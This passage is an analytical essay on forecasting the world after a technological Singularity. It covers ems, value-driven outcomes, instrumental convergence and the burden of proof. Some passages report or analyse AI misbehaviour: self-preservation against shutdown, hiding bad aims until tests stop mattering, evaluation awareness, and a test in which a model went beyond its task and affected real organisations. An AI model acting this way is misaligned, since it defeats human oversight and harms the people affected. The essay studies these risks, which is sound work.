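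The most damaging objection is that ems probably won't arrive before other kinds of human-level AI. Hanson had asked AI researchers how far their specialities had come in twenty years, and they typically answered 5 to 10% of the way to human ability. At that rate, reaching human ability would take centuries, leaving plenty of time to emulate a brain first. AI has since progressed much faster than that estimate implied. Systems trained on data now prove major theorems, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

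Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who reviewed the book in 2016, thought that Hanson's world was not strange enough. If competition is so fierce, he asked, why would ems keep human habits and wishes that don't help them work? Hanson answers that an emulated brain would be like an old, tangled computer program, which engineers can run but don't understand well enough to redesign. They would make only small adjustments, so ems would stay recognisably human for as long as the period lasted. This reply is reasonable for emulated brains, but it doesn't apply to today's AI systems, which did not start out human.

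Others object that governments would forbid most of this. Hanson replies that a world with little regulation is easier to analyse and a useful baseline, and that places that allowed ems would soon outgrow those that didn't. In the book he claims only that his analysis should usefully inform at least 30% of the futures that meet his main assumptions, and at least 10% of all futures. He thought that was enough to make the work worthwhile, since hardly anybody was studying such futures in detail.

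He was right to be modest about the details, because the chance that all of them are true falls with each one added. If ten independent claims each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 11%. The argument about wages is much stronger than the rest. It assumes that workers are cheap to copy and that their owners compete, and it applies whether the workers are emulated brains or systems like Claude. It could still fail if a single owner of all the copies kept the price high, if a government limited copying, or if people went on paying for human nurses or musicians because they are human.

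### Following the values to their destination

Nick Bostrom suspected in 1998 that there might be no competition to analyse, because one superintelligence might end up in charge. He thought we should then ask what it wants. A superintelligence with advanced technology could reshape the world to suit its values, so the world should move towards whichever state scores highest on those values and stay there. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, comparing the possible courses of events to tracks. It extends Vingean uncertainty from chess to the whole future, because if we know the superintelligence's values, we can predict the outcome even though we can't foresee its moves.

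He also argued that we could probably know the superintelligence's values, at least roughly. People will build it, so they should be able to choose what it cares about. In his view, it won't later change its most basic values, and it won't rebel merely because it is intelligent, since rebellion is at most a human tendency. He thought a superintelligence could plausibly have the sole goal of turning matter into as many park benches as possible, but that nobody would have a reason to build one. We can therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold when superintelligence is built, and each entry gives one possible future. He thought only a serious mistake would produce a superintelligence with values its makers hadn't intended.

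Even if we knew a superintelligence's values, it might be hard to work out what they would lead to. Bostrom gives the example of a universe with as much pleasure as possible. Nobody knows what physical structure would contain the most pleasure.

It is also unclear how accurately we would need to know the values. Imagine a superintelligence that divides all the matter it controls between pleasure and knowledge. Suppose each unit of matter adds 1.01 points if it goes to pleasure and 1 point if it goes to knowledge. The best plan is then to put everything into pleasure. If its makers had meant the first figure to be 0.99, the best plan would have been to put everything into knowledge, so a 2% error moves all the matter from one use to the other. But suppose instead that each further unit of the same thing adds less value than the last, with value growing as the logarithm of the amount. Then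 about 50.2% of the matter goes to pleasure with a weight of 1.01, and about 49.7% with a weight of 0.99, so the same error makes almost no difference. Rough knowledge of a superintelligence's values is useful only if small errors in them have small effects, as in the second case, and if the values leave out nothing that matters to us.

Bostrom's most doubtful assumption is that an AI will have the values its makers intend unless they make a serious mistake. He had largely abandoned this optimism by 2014, when he devoted much of *Superintelligence* to the difficulty of giving a machine the right goals. We can now compare the assumption with a company's attempt to check the values of its own AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment (aims that differ from those their makers intended) without the company knowing.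 The report bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to produce misaligned models, the current models' training, and tests of their behavior.

METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and much less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not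 run new tests on the models.

The review shows that the models' makers can't yet demonstrate that the models have the right values, though it doesn't show that the values are wrong. Bostrom's method requires someone to know whether they are right. The main source of reassurance is that the models' capabilities are limited, which would not be true of a superintelligence.

Models have sometimes acted against their makers' wishes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which a British government institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and had the model's usual safeguards against hacking switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and did things that affected real people and organisations, which neither the testers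 nor Anthropic wanted.

Tests are also less informative when a model can tell it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged this awareness to have shaped a real choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how this changes the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size.

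Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. An aligned model always passes the test, while a misaligned one recognises the test, and so passes, nine times out of ten. A single pass lowers your estimate only to 9.1%. Passing twenty independent tests would lower it to about 1.3%, but if the tests resemble one another, a model that recognises one will probably recognise the rest. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, concludes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, because it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught them to do well on the tests.

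An AI may also lack a single set of values, which would make prediction harder. Anthropic treats misalignment that appears only in some situations as a separate risk from pervasive misalignment. A system that pursued one aim when writing code and another when giving advice would have no single state of the world as its overall goal. The track hypothesis would then not apply to it, unless the system became more consistent as it became more capable.

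### Means that most goals share

Forecasters can ask what a superintelligence would need even if they don't know what it wants. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, considers a seemingly harmless robot built only to play good chess. The robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so unless its makers take special care, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It could play better with more computing power, so it also has a reason to acquire computers and the money to buy them. Nobody gave the robot these aims, which follow from wanting to play good chess and being good at planning.

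Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Under his instrumental convergence thesis, certain means are useful for a very wide range of goals, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, preservation of present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The thesis also supports his 1998 forecast that a superintelligence would spread through space, where most of the resources are.

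A simple calculation shows why the thesis is plausible. Suppose an agent can let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If we know nothing about its goals, and each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one it wants most, it will stay on nine times out of ten. This assumes that the agent plans ahead, cares about outcomes and can get what it wants by staying on. It also assumes that the agent's goals are like a random draw, but AI companies don't pick goals at random, and they may manage to train systems that accept being shut down.

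In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine how much of Bostrom's list applies to an agent with random desires. He found that such an agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more options later. He found no such tendency towards the other items, such as acquiring resources or improving itself. He concluded that the thesis gives at best weak support to Bostrom's further claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

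The philosopher Christian Tarsney considers such doubts in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but agrees that the claim may not help us predict much, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. An agent choosing between a billion dollars and command of an army, for example, might reasonably pick either. But he argues that the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of getting absolute or near-absolute power, since an agent that can have both the money and the army doesn't need to choose.

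If Tarsney is right, instrumental convergence is a poor guide to today's AI systems and a better one to a superintelligence with no serious rivals, the case where the other methods are least informative. We still couldn't use it to predict how the superintelligence would use its resources. It would also fail for an agent whose goal takes few resources to achieve, such as a machine whose only goal is to finish one proof by Friday.

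### From firm to weak

The firmest predictions answer few of the questions people ask about the future, and Nielsen admitted that his own constraints were "arguably not so interesting". The order of the middle rows below is debatable. Conjectured limits rank above shared means because researchers have tried for decades to break those limits, whereas nobody has yet observed a superintelligence. The argument about wages ranks next because it depends on competition and the law as well as on what AI can do. The prediction that makers will get the future they want ranks lower because nobody can yet check what an AI wants.

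| Kind of prediction | Example | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theorem | No computer program will always be able to tell whether two four-dimensional shapes are the same. | An error in the proof, or a machine that can do what no computer can |
| Well-tested physical law | No signal from Earth will reach Mars in less than three minutes. | New physics |
| Conjectured limit on computation | Finding settings for *n* on-off variables will always take about 2ⁿ steps in the worst case. | A better algorithm |
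| Shared means | A superintelligence with far-reaching goals and no serious rivals will protect itself and gather resources. | Goals that are cheap to achieve, or training that makes it accept limits |
| Economic tendency | Wages for work that AI can do will fall towards the cost of running the AI. | A monopoly, legal limits on copying, or a preference for human workers |
| Destination set by values | The world will end up much as the makers of the first superintelligence wanted. | Unintended values, or several superintelligences that want different things |
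| Detailed society | Most workers will be copies of a few hundred people. | The failure of any one of many assumptions |

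## Is it unfair to criticise a particular prediction?

Most predictions about the world after the Singularity are far less secure than a theorem or a law of physics, so they attract criticism. Some people answer that the criticism is unfair because nobody can foresee that world. Set out as an argument, this unpredictability defence runs as follows:

1. Nobody can foresee the post-Singularity world.
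2. Anyone who criticises a prediction about that world is claiming to foresee it.
3. So the criticism is unwarranted.

The conclusion would follow if both premises were true. But premise 1 undermines the prediction as much as it undermines the criticism, and premise 2 is false of most criticisms.

### What premise 1 does to the prediction

Someone who predicts that superintelligent machines will give everybody unlimited wealth can't defend that prediction by saying that nobody can predict anything after the Singularity. If that is true, they can't predict unlimited wealth either. Both the prediction and the criticism of it would have to be dropped, leaving no reason to believe in unlimited wealth. Saying that unlimited wealth is possible doesn't show that it will happen, since it is also possible that the machines will leave everyone poor.

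Few people hold premise 1 consistently. In the online *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil predicted that superintelligences would seem to unenhanced humans like "their transcendent servants", able to meet all human needs with a trivial part of their capacity. Vinge, who had told Wired that everything after the Singularity was completely unknowable, called this "one of the more plausible scenarios". Ranking scenarios by plausibility requires some evidence about them, and such evidence can count against a scenario as well as for it.

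The weak unpredictability claim, that the post-Singularity world is merely harder to foresee, weakens criticism of a prediction and support for it to the same degree. Suppose you give a prediction a 50% chance of coming true, and a critic produces evidence that would normally lower your estimate to 20%. If you think there is an even chance that this evidence is worthless for the post-Singularity world, you should lower your estimate only to about 35%, halfway between 20% and 50%. Likewise, favourable evidence that would normally raise your estimate to 80% should raise it only to 65%.

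### What critics claim

Criticisms of predictions about the Singularity differ in how much foresight they need, as do criticisms of other predictions. If your neighbour says that ticket 4,721 will win the lottery, you can tell him he has no reason to think so without knowing which ticket will win. You can also tell him that it will lose, and you will very probably be right. The table sorts criticisms of Singularity predictions into five kinds, with examples that criticise the promise of unlimited wealth.

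| What the critic claims | Example | Does the defence answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction will not come true. | "The machines will keep everything for themselves." | Partly, since the critic also needs evidence about that world |
| The prediction is unsupported. | "You have given no reason to think the machines will share what they make." | No. If nobody can foresee that world, the critic is right. |
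| The prediction is incoherent. | "Not everybody can be richer than everybody else." | No |
| The prediction breaks a known limit. | "Unlimited wealth would take unlimited energy." | No, unless the limit is only a conjecture |
| The prediction rests on a doubtful claim about the period before the Singularity. | "You assume that governments will already be sharing out the gains from AI." | No |

The defence that the post-Singularity world is hard to predict works best against critics who offer an equally detailed forecast of their own, because they need as much evidence as the person they are criticising. Critics who only deny a detailed prediction need less evidence, because any one detailed prediction is probably wrong when many other outcomes are possible.

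A critic can call a prediction unsupported without claiming that it is false. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews a book which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Unsettled questions may still be resolved in a way that supports the book's argument.

Contradictions are a fault only within a single prediction. In 1998 Vinge warned his critics that his conjectures and scenarios were not consistent with one another, which he said was natural for scenarios. He was right, since a gardener may sensibly consider both a wet summer and a dry one. But no amount of intelligence could bring about a scenario that requires the same summer to be both wet and dry.

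A critic who argues that a prediction exceeds some limit needs that limit to be a theorem or a well-tested law of physics. If it is only a conjecture, the defender can fairly reply that a cleverer mind might get past it, since conjectures can turn out to be false, as the original 3SUM hypothesis did.

Premise 1 is about the world after the Singularity, so it can't protect claims about the years before it from criticism. Many predictions depend on such claims, such as how quickly AI will improve on the way to superintelligence or how many companies will have it. People can use ordinary evidence to argue about these claims.

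### Appeals to the will of God

By 1998 Anders Sandberg had noticed that the defence was stopping people from thinking. He distinguished three ideas called "Singularity": that people will turn into something completely different and unknowable, that progress will eventually stop accelerating and begin to slow, and that there is a date beyond which we cannot predict. He considered the idea of a transformation the most dangerous because it was the most overwhelming. Many discussions of it ended with "But we cannot predict anything about the post singularity world!", as a believer might end one by appealing to the will of God. The idea also made many people feel helpless, because they saw the change as all-powerful and inevitable.

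The philosopher John Danaher later developed a similar comparison carefully in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). He starts from the old argument that pointless suffering is evidence against a good and all-powerful God. When a deer burns to death in a forest fire with nobody near, for example, its suffering seems to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none. Sceptical theists reply that human minds are too limited to judge, because God may have reasons we can't understand. Rob Lovering, another philosopher, argued that this reply also undermines every argument for God's existence, since each relies on some claim about what God would or would not do.

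Danaher found a similar argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argues that a machine's good behaviour in repeated tests does not show that it is benevolent, because a clever machine with bad aims might behave well until nobody could stop it. Danaher, who sympathised with worries about AI, left open whether the parallel shows that Bostrom's position is absurd or that people should worry even more than Bostrom does.

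Bostrom's argument is more defensible than the unpredictability defence, though. He gives a specific reason to distrust one kind of evidence: a machine with bad aims would have an incentive to pass the tests. The unpredictability defence dismisses all evidence about the post-Singularity world, so Lovering's objection applies to it in full. Someone who uses this defence against a critic also dismisses any evidence for his own forecast.

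### Forecasts with dates

The defence is especially hard to reconcile with dated forecasts, such as the extension of Moore's law to 2099 that Yudkowsky used as an example. If premise 1 is true, the curve is not evidence about 2099 or any other year after the Singularity.

There are two ways to avoid the contradiction. One is to trust the curve only up to the Singularity, which means giving up the forecast for 2099. The other is to hold that computing power in 2099 is predictable but politics is not. This is a reasonable position, and a version of the weak unpredictability claim. But anyone who accepts evidence for a forecast of computing power must also consider evidence against it, so the forecast is still open to criticism.

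Yudkowsky complained that people mash the three schools of Singularity thought into "Singularity paste". An audience that hears them as one theory can easily miss the contradiction when a speaker uses a smooth curve to make the Singularity sound certain, then cites unpredictability to turn away questions about what the curve leads to.

### When a refuted story leaves the claim standing

People who use the defence are often trying to make a better point, which is that refuting one detailed story about the Singularity does not show that nothing extraordinary will happen. Critics may talk as if it does. Vinge separated the general claim from the details from the start. According to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), he argued in 1983 that we could be surer of the Singularity than of the technical process that would bring it about. He wrote that this process "cannot yet be predicted"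 but was also "not important".

How much a refutation matters depends on how much of the probability the refuted story carried. Let *g* be the probability you give to a general claim, such as that superintelligence will transform the world within ten years of its creation. Let *s* be the part of that probability that comes from one scenario. If someone rules the scenario out completely, the general claim is left with a probability of

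(*g* − *s*)/(1 − *s*).

We subtract *s* from the top because the claim can no longer come true through that scenario, and from the bottom because the scenario is no longer a possible future.

If the general claim has a probability of *g* = 0.4 and a critic refutes a scenario that accounted for 0.02 of it, the claim's probability falls to 0.38/0.98, or about 0.39, so the criticism hardly weakens the claim. If the scenario accounted for 0.30, the probability falls to 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14, and the critic has refuted most of the case for the claim.

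Critics naturally attack the most vivid story, but vivid stories tend to be improbable because they contain many details. When a story fails, believers are tempted to decide that it never mattered much. It would be fairer for them to say beforehand how much of their case depends on it.

Each scenario ruled out makes the claim a little less probable, and these reductions add up, even if a believer also objects that countless other scenarios remain. If the 0.4 consisted of twenty separate scenarios worth 0.02 each, ruling out ten would lower the claim's probability to 0.25, and ruling out nineteen would lower it to about 0.03. Someone who stays at 0.4 throughout must have a reason for the claim that doesn't depend on the scenarios, and the critic is entitled to ask what it is.

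Criticism can work faster when scenarios share an assumption. Suppose fifteen of the twenty scenarios require AI to pass from below human level to far above it within weeks. A critic who shows that this can't happen lowers the claim's probability by 0.30, to 0.14, with one argument. Doubtful claims about the period before the Singularity are therefore good targets for criticism, because many different futures may depend on the same one.

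### Why the sky is quiet

Vinge made his own prediction about superhuman minds when he discussed the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere in a universe so large and old. He told Wired that the two standard explanations were that alien civilisations destroy themselves or that they are "so weird there's no way to interact with them". He had come to give the second a lot of weight. He later told Gizmodo that the paradox was in some ways "the space-like analog of the Singularity". On this view, we can't make sense of distant alien minds for the same reason we can't make sense of minds after the Singularity.

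Bostrom disagreed in his 1998 comment. He thought a superintelligence would colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, since it could use the resources there for almost any purpose. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a wave of colonisation moving at a tenth of the speed of light would cross it in about a million years. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old. If even one civilisation had begun such a wave a few million years before us, it should have reached us by now.

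The objection that Bostrom cannot know how superhuman minds behave applies equally to Vinge, whose explanation requires all of them to do nothing that we would notice. Suppose that fifty civilisations in our galaxy have passed through a Singularity, and that each independently had a 90% chance of leaving no visible trace. The chance that all fifty left none is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Vinge's explanation therefore requires some reason why they all end up alike, such as a way of life so attractive that every advanced mind chooses it. Strangeness alone is not such a reason, because if anything we should expect strange minds to differ from one another, and some of them to be conspicuous.

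Bostrom's argument is a good objection to Vinge's explanation of the Fermi paradox, but not to the Singularity itself. We may see no signs of aliens because none exist, or because none got as far as we have. In his 1998 replies, Vinge wrote that intelligence as "a self-lethal adaptation" would explain the paradox better than the Singularity does. He could concede this and still expect superhuman intelligence on Earth, because his reasons for expecting it had nothing to do with aliens.

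### A universe full of computation

Kurzweil made a much grander prediction in a 2005 book that Fisher and Severini quote. He wrote that intelligence would spread from the Earth and "saturate" the universe, "reorganizing matter and energy to provide an optimal level of computation". He put the Singularity, which he described as a fusion of human and artificial intelligence, in the mid-2040s, so his prediction about the universe concerns the world after it.

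One objection is that a known limit prevents intelligence from Earth from saturating the universe unless it can travel faster than light. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and galaxies that are far enough away recede too fast for anything leaving Earth today to reach them, even at the speed of light. In principle, we could still reach only about 5% of the volume of the observable universe.

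A defender might answer that a superintelligence could discover new physics. But the prediction would then depend on physics that nobody knows. The same discoveries might also reveal a better use for matter than computation.

A second objection is that the prediction is unsupported. Kurzweil derives it from what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, but he holds that each technology builds on the ones before it, so that a series of ever steeper S-curves adds up to exponential growth. He traces this pattern back to the Big Bang and extends it past the Singularity.

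Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose early research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's book, replied that the whole series might be the middle part of one large S-curve. The data can't easily settle this, because an S-curve starts out looking exponential. In the standard version, a quantity that has reached a given fraction of its ceiling lies that fraction below the exponential curve it began on. The gap is 1% at 1% of the ceiling, which ordinary measurement error would hide, and grows to 50% at half the ceiling. Kurzweil answered that he and Modis simply disagree about how long the levelling off will take.

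In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected the share of people using it to settle at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising. Fisher and Severini reasonably take this as a warning against trusting S-curves any more than exponentials. But Modis's objection to Kurzweil doesn't depend on his own forecasts. He can be wrong about where one curve levels off and still be right that Kurzweil hasn't shown that the larger curve will never level off. Premise 2 is clearly false in this case.

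Even if computation could fill the universe, it would do so only if whoever was in charge wanted it to. A superintelligence might care only about looking after one planet, though Kurzweil calls the Singularity our "destiny". This objection relies on our ignorance of the post-Singularity world, so defending the prediction by saying that world is hard to predict would only strengthen the objection.

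None of these objections rules out the more modest claim that intelligence from Earth will one day spread to many other stars. The chance that it will saturate the universe is probably only a very small part of the chance that it will spread that far, so Kurzweil's readers could give up the grander prediction without changing their minds about much else.

### Describing the claws and the beak

People who fear that superintelligence will cause a catastrophe are often asked exactly how it would happen. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl before they have worked out how to tame one. Douthat, in *Fear of an A.I. Pundit*, pointed out that the sparrows at least know what an owl is, while people who warn about AI lack "a clear description of the claws and beak". He conceded that this doesn't make them wrong, but noted that people usually restrict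 a technology after they have seen what it can do. The treaties banning nuclear tests, for example, came after Hiroshima.

Michael Nielsen thinks the question of how superintelligence would lead to disaster is fair but unusually hard to answer. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he recalls that Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein explained to President Roosevelt which materials would split and how the process would run away, rather than offering a mere intuition about nuclear weapons. He sees three obstacles to explaining the danger of superintelligence in the same way. Any route to disaster that a person can describe did not take superhuman intelligence to find. An argument strong enough to convince everybody would probably lead them to prevent the disaster. And people who can think of plausible routes are wisely reluctant to publish them.

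These obstacles explain why a well-founded fear might lack details, but they are not evidence that the fear is well founded, because someone with no good argument would also lack details.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares try to supply the missing argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Kraus reviewed, and in an online supplement. The supplement, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, makes the familiar point that it is much easier to predict that the chess program Stockfish will win than to predict its moves. According to Adler's *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book calls predictions about the path "hard calls" and predictions about the endpoint "easy calls". For example, anybody can tell that an ice cube in a cup of water will melt, even though nobody can follow the molecules.

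This is a good answer to someone who demands the exact sequence of events, but it doesn't settle whether the endpoint is easy to predict. An ice cube will melt in a cup on the kitchen table but not in a cup of ice-cold water inside a freezer, and we can tell the cases apart because we know about temperature. Likewise, we expect Stockfish to win because we know its goal, its skill and the rules, which give both sides the same pieces. Most of the book's critics dispute whether we know the corresponding things about superintelligence, and they can do so without predicting how events would unfold.

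*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that Yudkowsky and Soares give almost no evidence that AI systems trained by present methods will have alien goals. The three critics run an AI company, so they have a stake in the answer. They compare the idea that friendly systems are hiding hostile motives to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Without specific evidence, they argue, nobody should believe it. The comparison is too reassuring, because we know far more about why people bake for their colleagues than about why an AI system behaves as it does. Still, answering the objection requires evidence about how training shapes goals. Stockfish doesn't provide that evidence, because its programmers chose its goal.

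Others dispute that the machine would control the outcome. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* notes that a superhuman chess program should lose to a grandmaster if it starts without its queen, and concludes that a superintelligence could also lose from a bad enough starting position.

Luck can also cancel an advantage in skill. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* argued that in a world as uncertain as ours, greater intelligence may help only on average over a long time, and so might not decide a single contest such as a struggle for world domination. A player with a 60% chance of winning each round will win the majority of 101 rounds about 98% of the time, but will lose any one round 40% of the time. However, this argument may not reassure people for long, because if they keep building machines more intelligent than themselves, there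 will be many contests, and they may not survive losing one. If they have a 5% chance of losing each contest, they have a 64% chance of losing at least one of twenty.

Clara Collier, a writer who is herself worried about superintelligence, raises a different objection in *More Was Possible*. She argues that the book's case depends on a premise about the period before superintelligence, that AI will jump rapidly from below human level to far above it. If it does, nobody can learn much from weaker systems, and people get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe. If AI improves more gradually, people can make mistakes with weaker systems and correct them. Yet the book states this premise in two sentences of its introduction and doesn't defend it. Yudkowsky replied that his argument doesn't need the premise. Collier disagrees, and she seems right at least that the certainty in the book's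 title depends on it, since gradual improvement would leave room for both success and failure.

In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, Collier added that no particular level of intelligence is enough to take over the world. She thinks that, over a wide range of abilities, the outcome would depend on how people and other AI systems responded.

Some criticisms apply to only one predicted scenario. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everybody on Earth suddenly falling over dead. AI Impacts published a reply arguing that this would probably doom the AI too in a society like today's, so people could lose without the AI winning. An AI that still relied on people to run its power stations would have a strong reason to keep them alive, but it could wait to kill them until it no longer needed them.

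The formula for refuted scenarios overstates the damage in a case like this because it leaves out what a capable opponent would do instead. Suppose one route accounted for 0.30 of a total probability of 0.4, and a machine that found this route closed would succeed by another nine times out of ten. The probability of the general claim then falls only to 0.37. Whether "nine times out of ten" is realistic depends on the machine's skill and control, so believers still have to argue that it would have them.

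Someone who fears an AI catastrophe can reasonably decline to say how it would unfold, but should still say what abilities a machine would need however it happened, and what would lead the machine to use them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that the AI systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. For that, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning and evading oversight, among other things. Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

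### Who has to give reasons

Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, place the burden of proof mainly on "transformationalists", who expect AI to match human abilities and change society profoundly, rather than on "skeptics", who doubt it. In their view, transformationalists have to show that a machine can be intelligent and that we could recognise it if it were, that history is regular enough over the long run to support forecasts, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Those who call the change inevitable must be certain of all three.

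The demand for certainty is fair because inevitability is a very strong claim. If each of the three points had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 51%. That would be high enough to say that AI may well transform society, but far too low to call the transformation inevitable.

But a more modest believer need not defend everything on the list, because AI could reach the human level through steady progress, without exponential growth in technology as a whole. Doubt about machine intelligence is also harder to sustain than when Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025. AI systems have since proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations, so believers have already met much of the burden of proof on that point. They have not met it for predictions about what superintelligence will do with the world, because these successes are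 little evidence for such predictions.

Skeptics must also justify their predictions. Some, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology over the long term. This doubt is a reason to distrust a forecast of a Singularity, but it is equally a reason to distrust a forecast that life in fifty years will be much like life today.

It therefore makes more sense to assign the burden of proof by claim than by side. Someone who calls a prediction unsupported need only point out what support is missing. Someone who says that it will not come true needs evidence, and someone who offers a detailed alternative needs much more. The more detailed and confidently stated the original prediction is, the more support the person who made it should give.

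Fisher and Severini add a practical reason to challenge people who call advanced AI inevitable. Vinge argued in 1993 that the advantages of being first would push competitors to keep developing it. Fisher and Severini agree that anyone who thinks the technology is coming anyway has a strong motive to build it before a rival does. They write that if it does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was.

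## Can claims about the Singularity be tested?

Once people have given their reasons for a prediction, the best way to find out who was right is to wait and see, but this works only if the prediction could turn out to be wrong. Popper called a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "Superhuman intelligence will exist by 2030" is falsifiable because we can check in 2031. Without a date, the claim is not falsifiable, because however long we wait, superhuman intelligence could still arrive later.

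Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, apply this idea to forecasts about AI. They count a statement as a prediction if it constrains our expectations, so that someone who believes it expects to see different things from someone who doesn't. Conditional forecasts qualify, and so do claims that something is impossible. Some impressive arguments constrain our expectations very little. Bruce Edmonds, for example, used a mathematical theorem to argue that no intelligence can outperform every other in all circumstances. His conclusion still allows for a superhuman AI that beats every person in every situation people will ever meet.

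The claim that anything may happen after the Singularity rules out no outcome. It gives people who believe it no more reason to expect universal wealth than extinction, and neither outcome would show that they were wrong.

### How evidence supports a claim

Careful forecasters usually give probabilities, which a single event can't contradict. If someone gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been a good one. Evidence supports a claim only if the claim made that evidence more likely than its rivals did. In numbers,

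odds after the evidence = odds before × *p*/*q*,

where *p* is the probability that the claim gave to the evidence and *q* is the probability that its rival gave.

Suppose that in 2020 one person's view implied a 60% chance that machines would be writing most of the leading AI companies' code by the end of 2026, and another's implied a 10% chance. It happened, so the odds shift by a factor of 6 towards the first view. If it hadn't happened, they would have shifted by a factor of 2.25 (90/40) towards the second. An event that was equally likely on both views would not have changed the odds.

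"Anything may happen" gives no probability to any event, so there is no value of *p* to put into the formula. Someone could repair the claim by listing 100 possible futures and giving each a 1% chance. If one of them came about, the odds would shift by 20:1 towards a rival forecast that had given it 20%, but by 10:1 towards the repaired claim if the rival forecast had given it only 0.1%. The repaired claim can gain support, but only because it has become a definite forecast, and the result depends on how its author drew up the list.

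The claim that nobody can foresee the post-Singularity world is different again because it is about forecasters. People could test it by sealing predictions now and opening them after a Singularity. If the predictions did much better than guesses, the strong unpredictability claim would be false. Nobody can complete that test yet, but Vinge also made claims about the years before the Singularity, which we can check now.

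### Vinge's dates

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the past thirty years. Forecasters can avoid being wrong by moving the deadline in this way, so Vinge named calendar years in his 1993 paper, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

He was right about 2005, but so was nearly everyone who doubted his 2030 date, so this is only weak evidence for his forecast. The later date was riskier. Suppose he gave a 90% chance to the 26 years from 2005 to 2030, spread evenly, and 5% each to the periods before and after. The chance of no superhuman intelligence by the end of 2026 was then 0.9 × 4/26 + 0.05, or about 19%. A sceptic who gave it only a 10% chance of arriving by then would have given a 90% chance that it would not. It has not arrived, since people still direct AI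 research and no machine outdoes them at nearly everything. On this evidence alone, the odds have shifted towards the sceptic by a factor of nearly five.

Other evidence favours Vinge. If superhuman intelligence were due by 2030, we would expect machines in 2026 to be doing a good deal of the work of mathematicians and programmers, and they are. The sceptic would have found this progress surprising. If it was ten times as likely on Vinge's view as on the sceptic's, it more than cancels the 5:1 ratio against him.

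He still has four years left, but that may not be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) contains forecasts for an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This is a much lower bar than superintelligence. One of the forecasters gives it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

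### Vinge's warning signs

In his 1998 replies, Vinge named several signs to watch for, including how people build large computer systems. If they kept engineering deterministic software that does exactly what its designers specified, he would bet against a Singularity. If very powerful systems came instead from "non-deterministic, biological approaches", he thought we were probably heading for one. He thought the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe in animal terms in ten or fifteen years.

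This was a good forecast. Neural networks, whose design loosely imitates the brain, began winning the main image-recognition contest in 2012, and the leading AI systems are now neural networks that engineers train rather than program rule by rule. The language has changed too. The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, describes a system that has "reflexes" early in its training and acquires "drives" later. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) acknowledges that this part was easy to get right because it was already true when the scenario came out.

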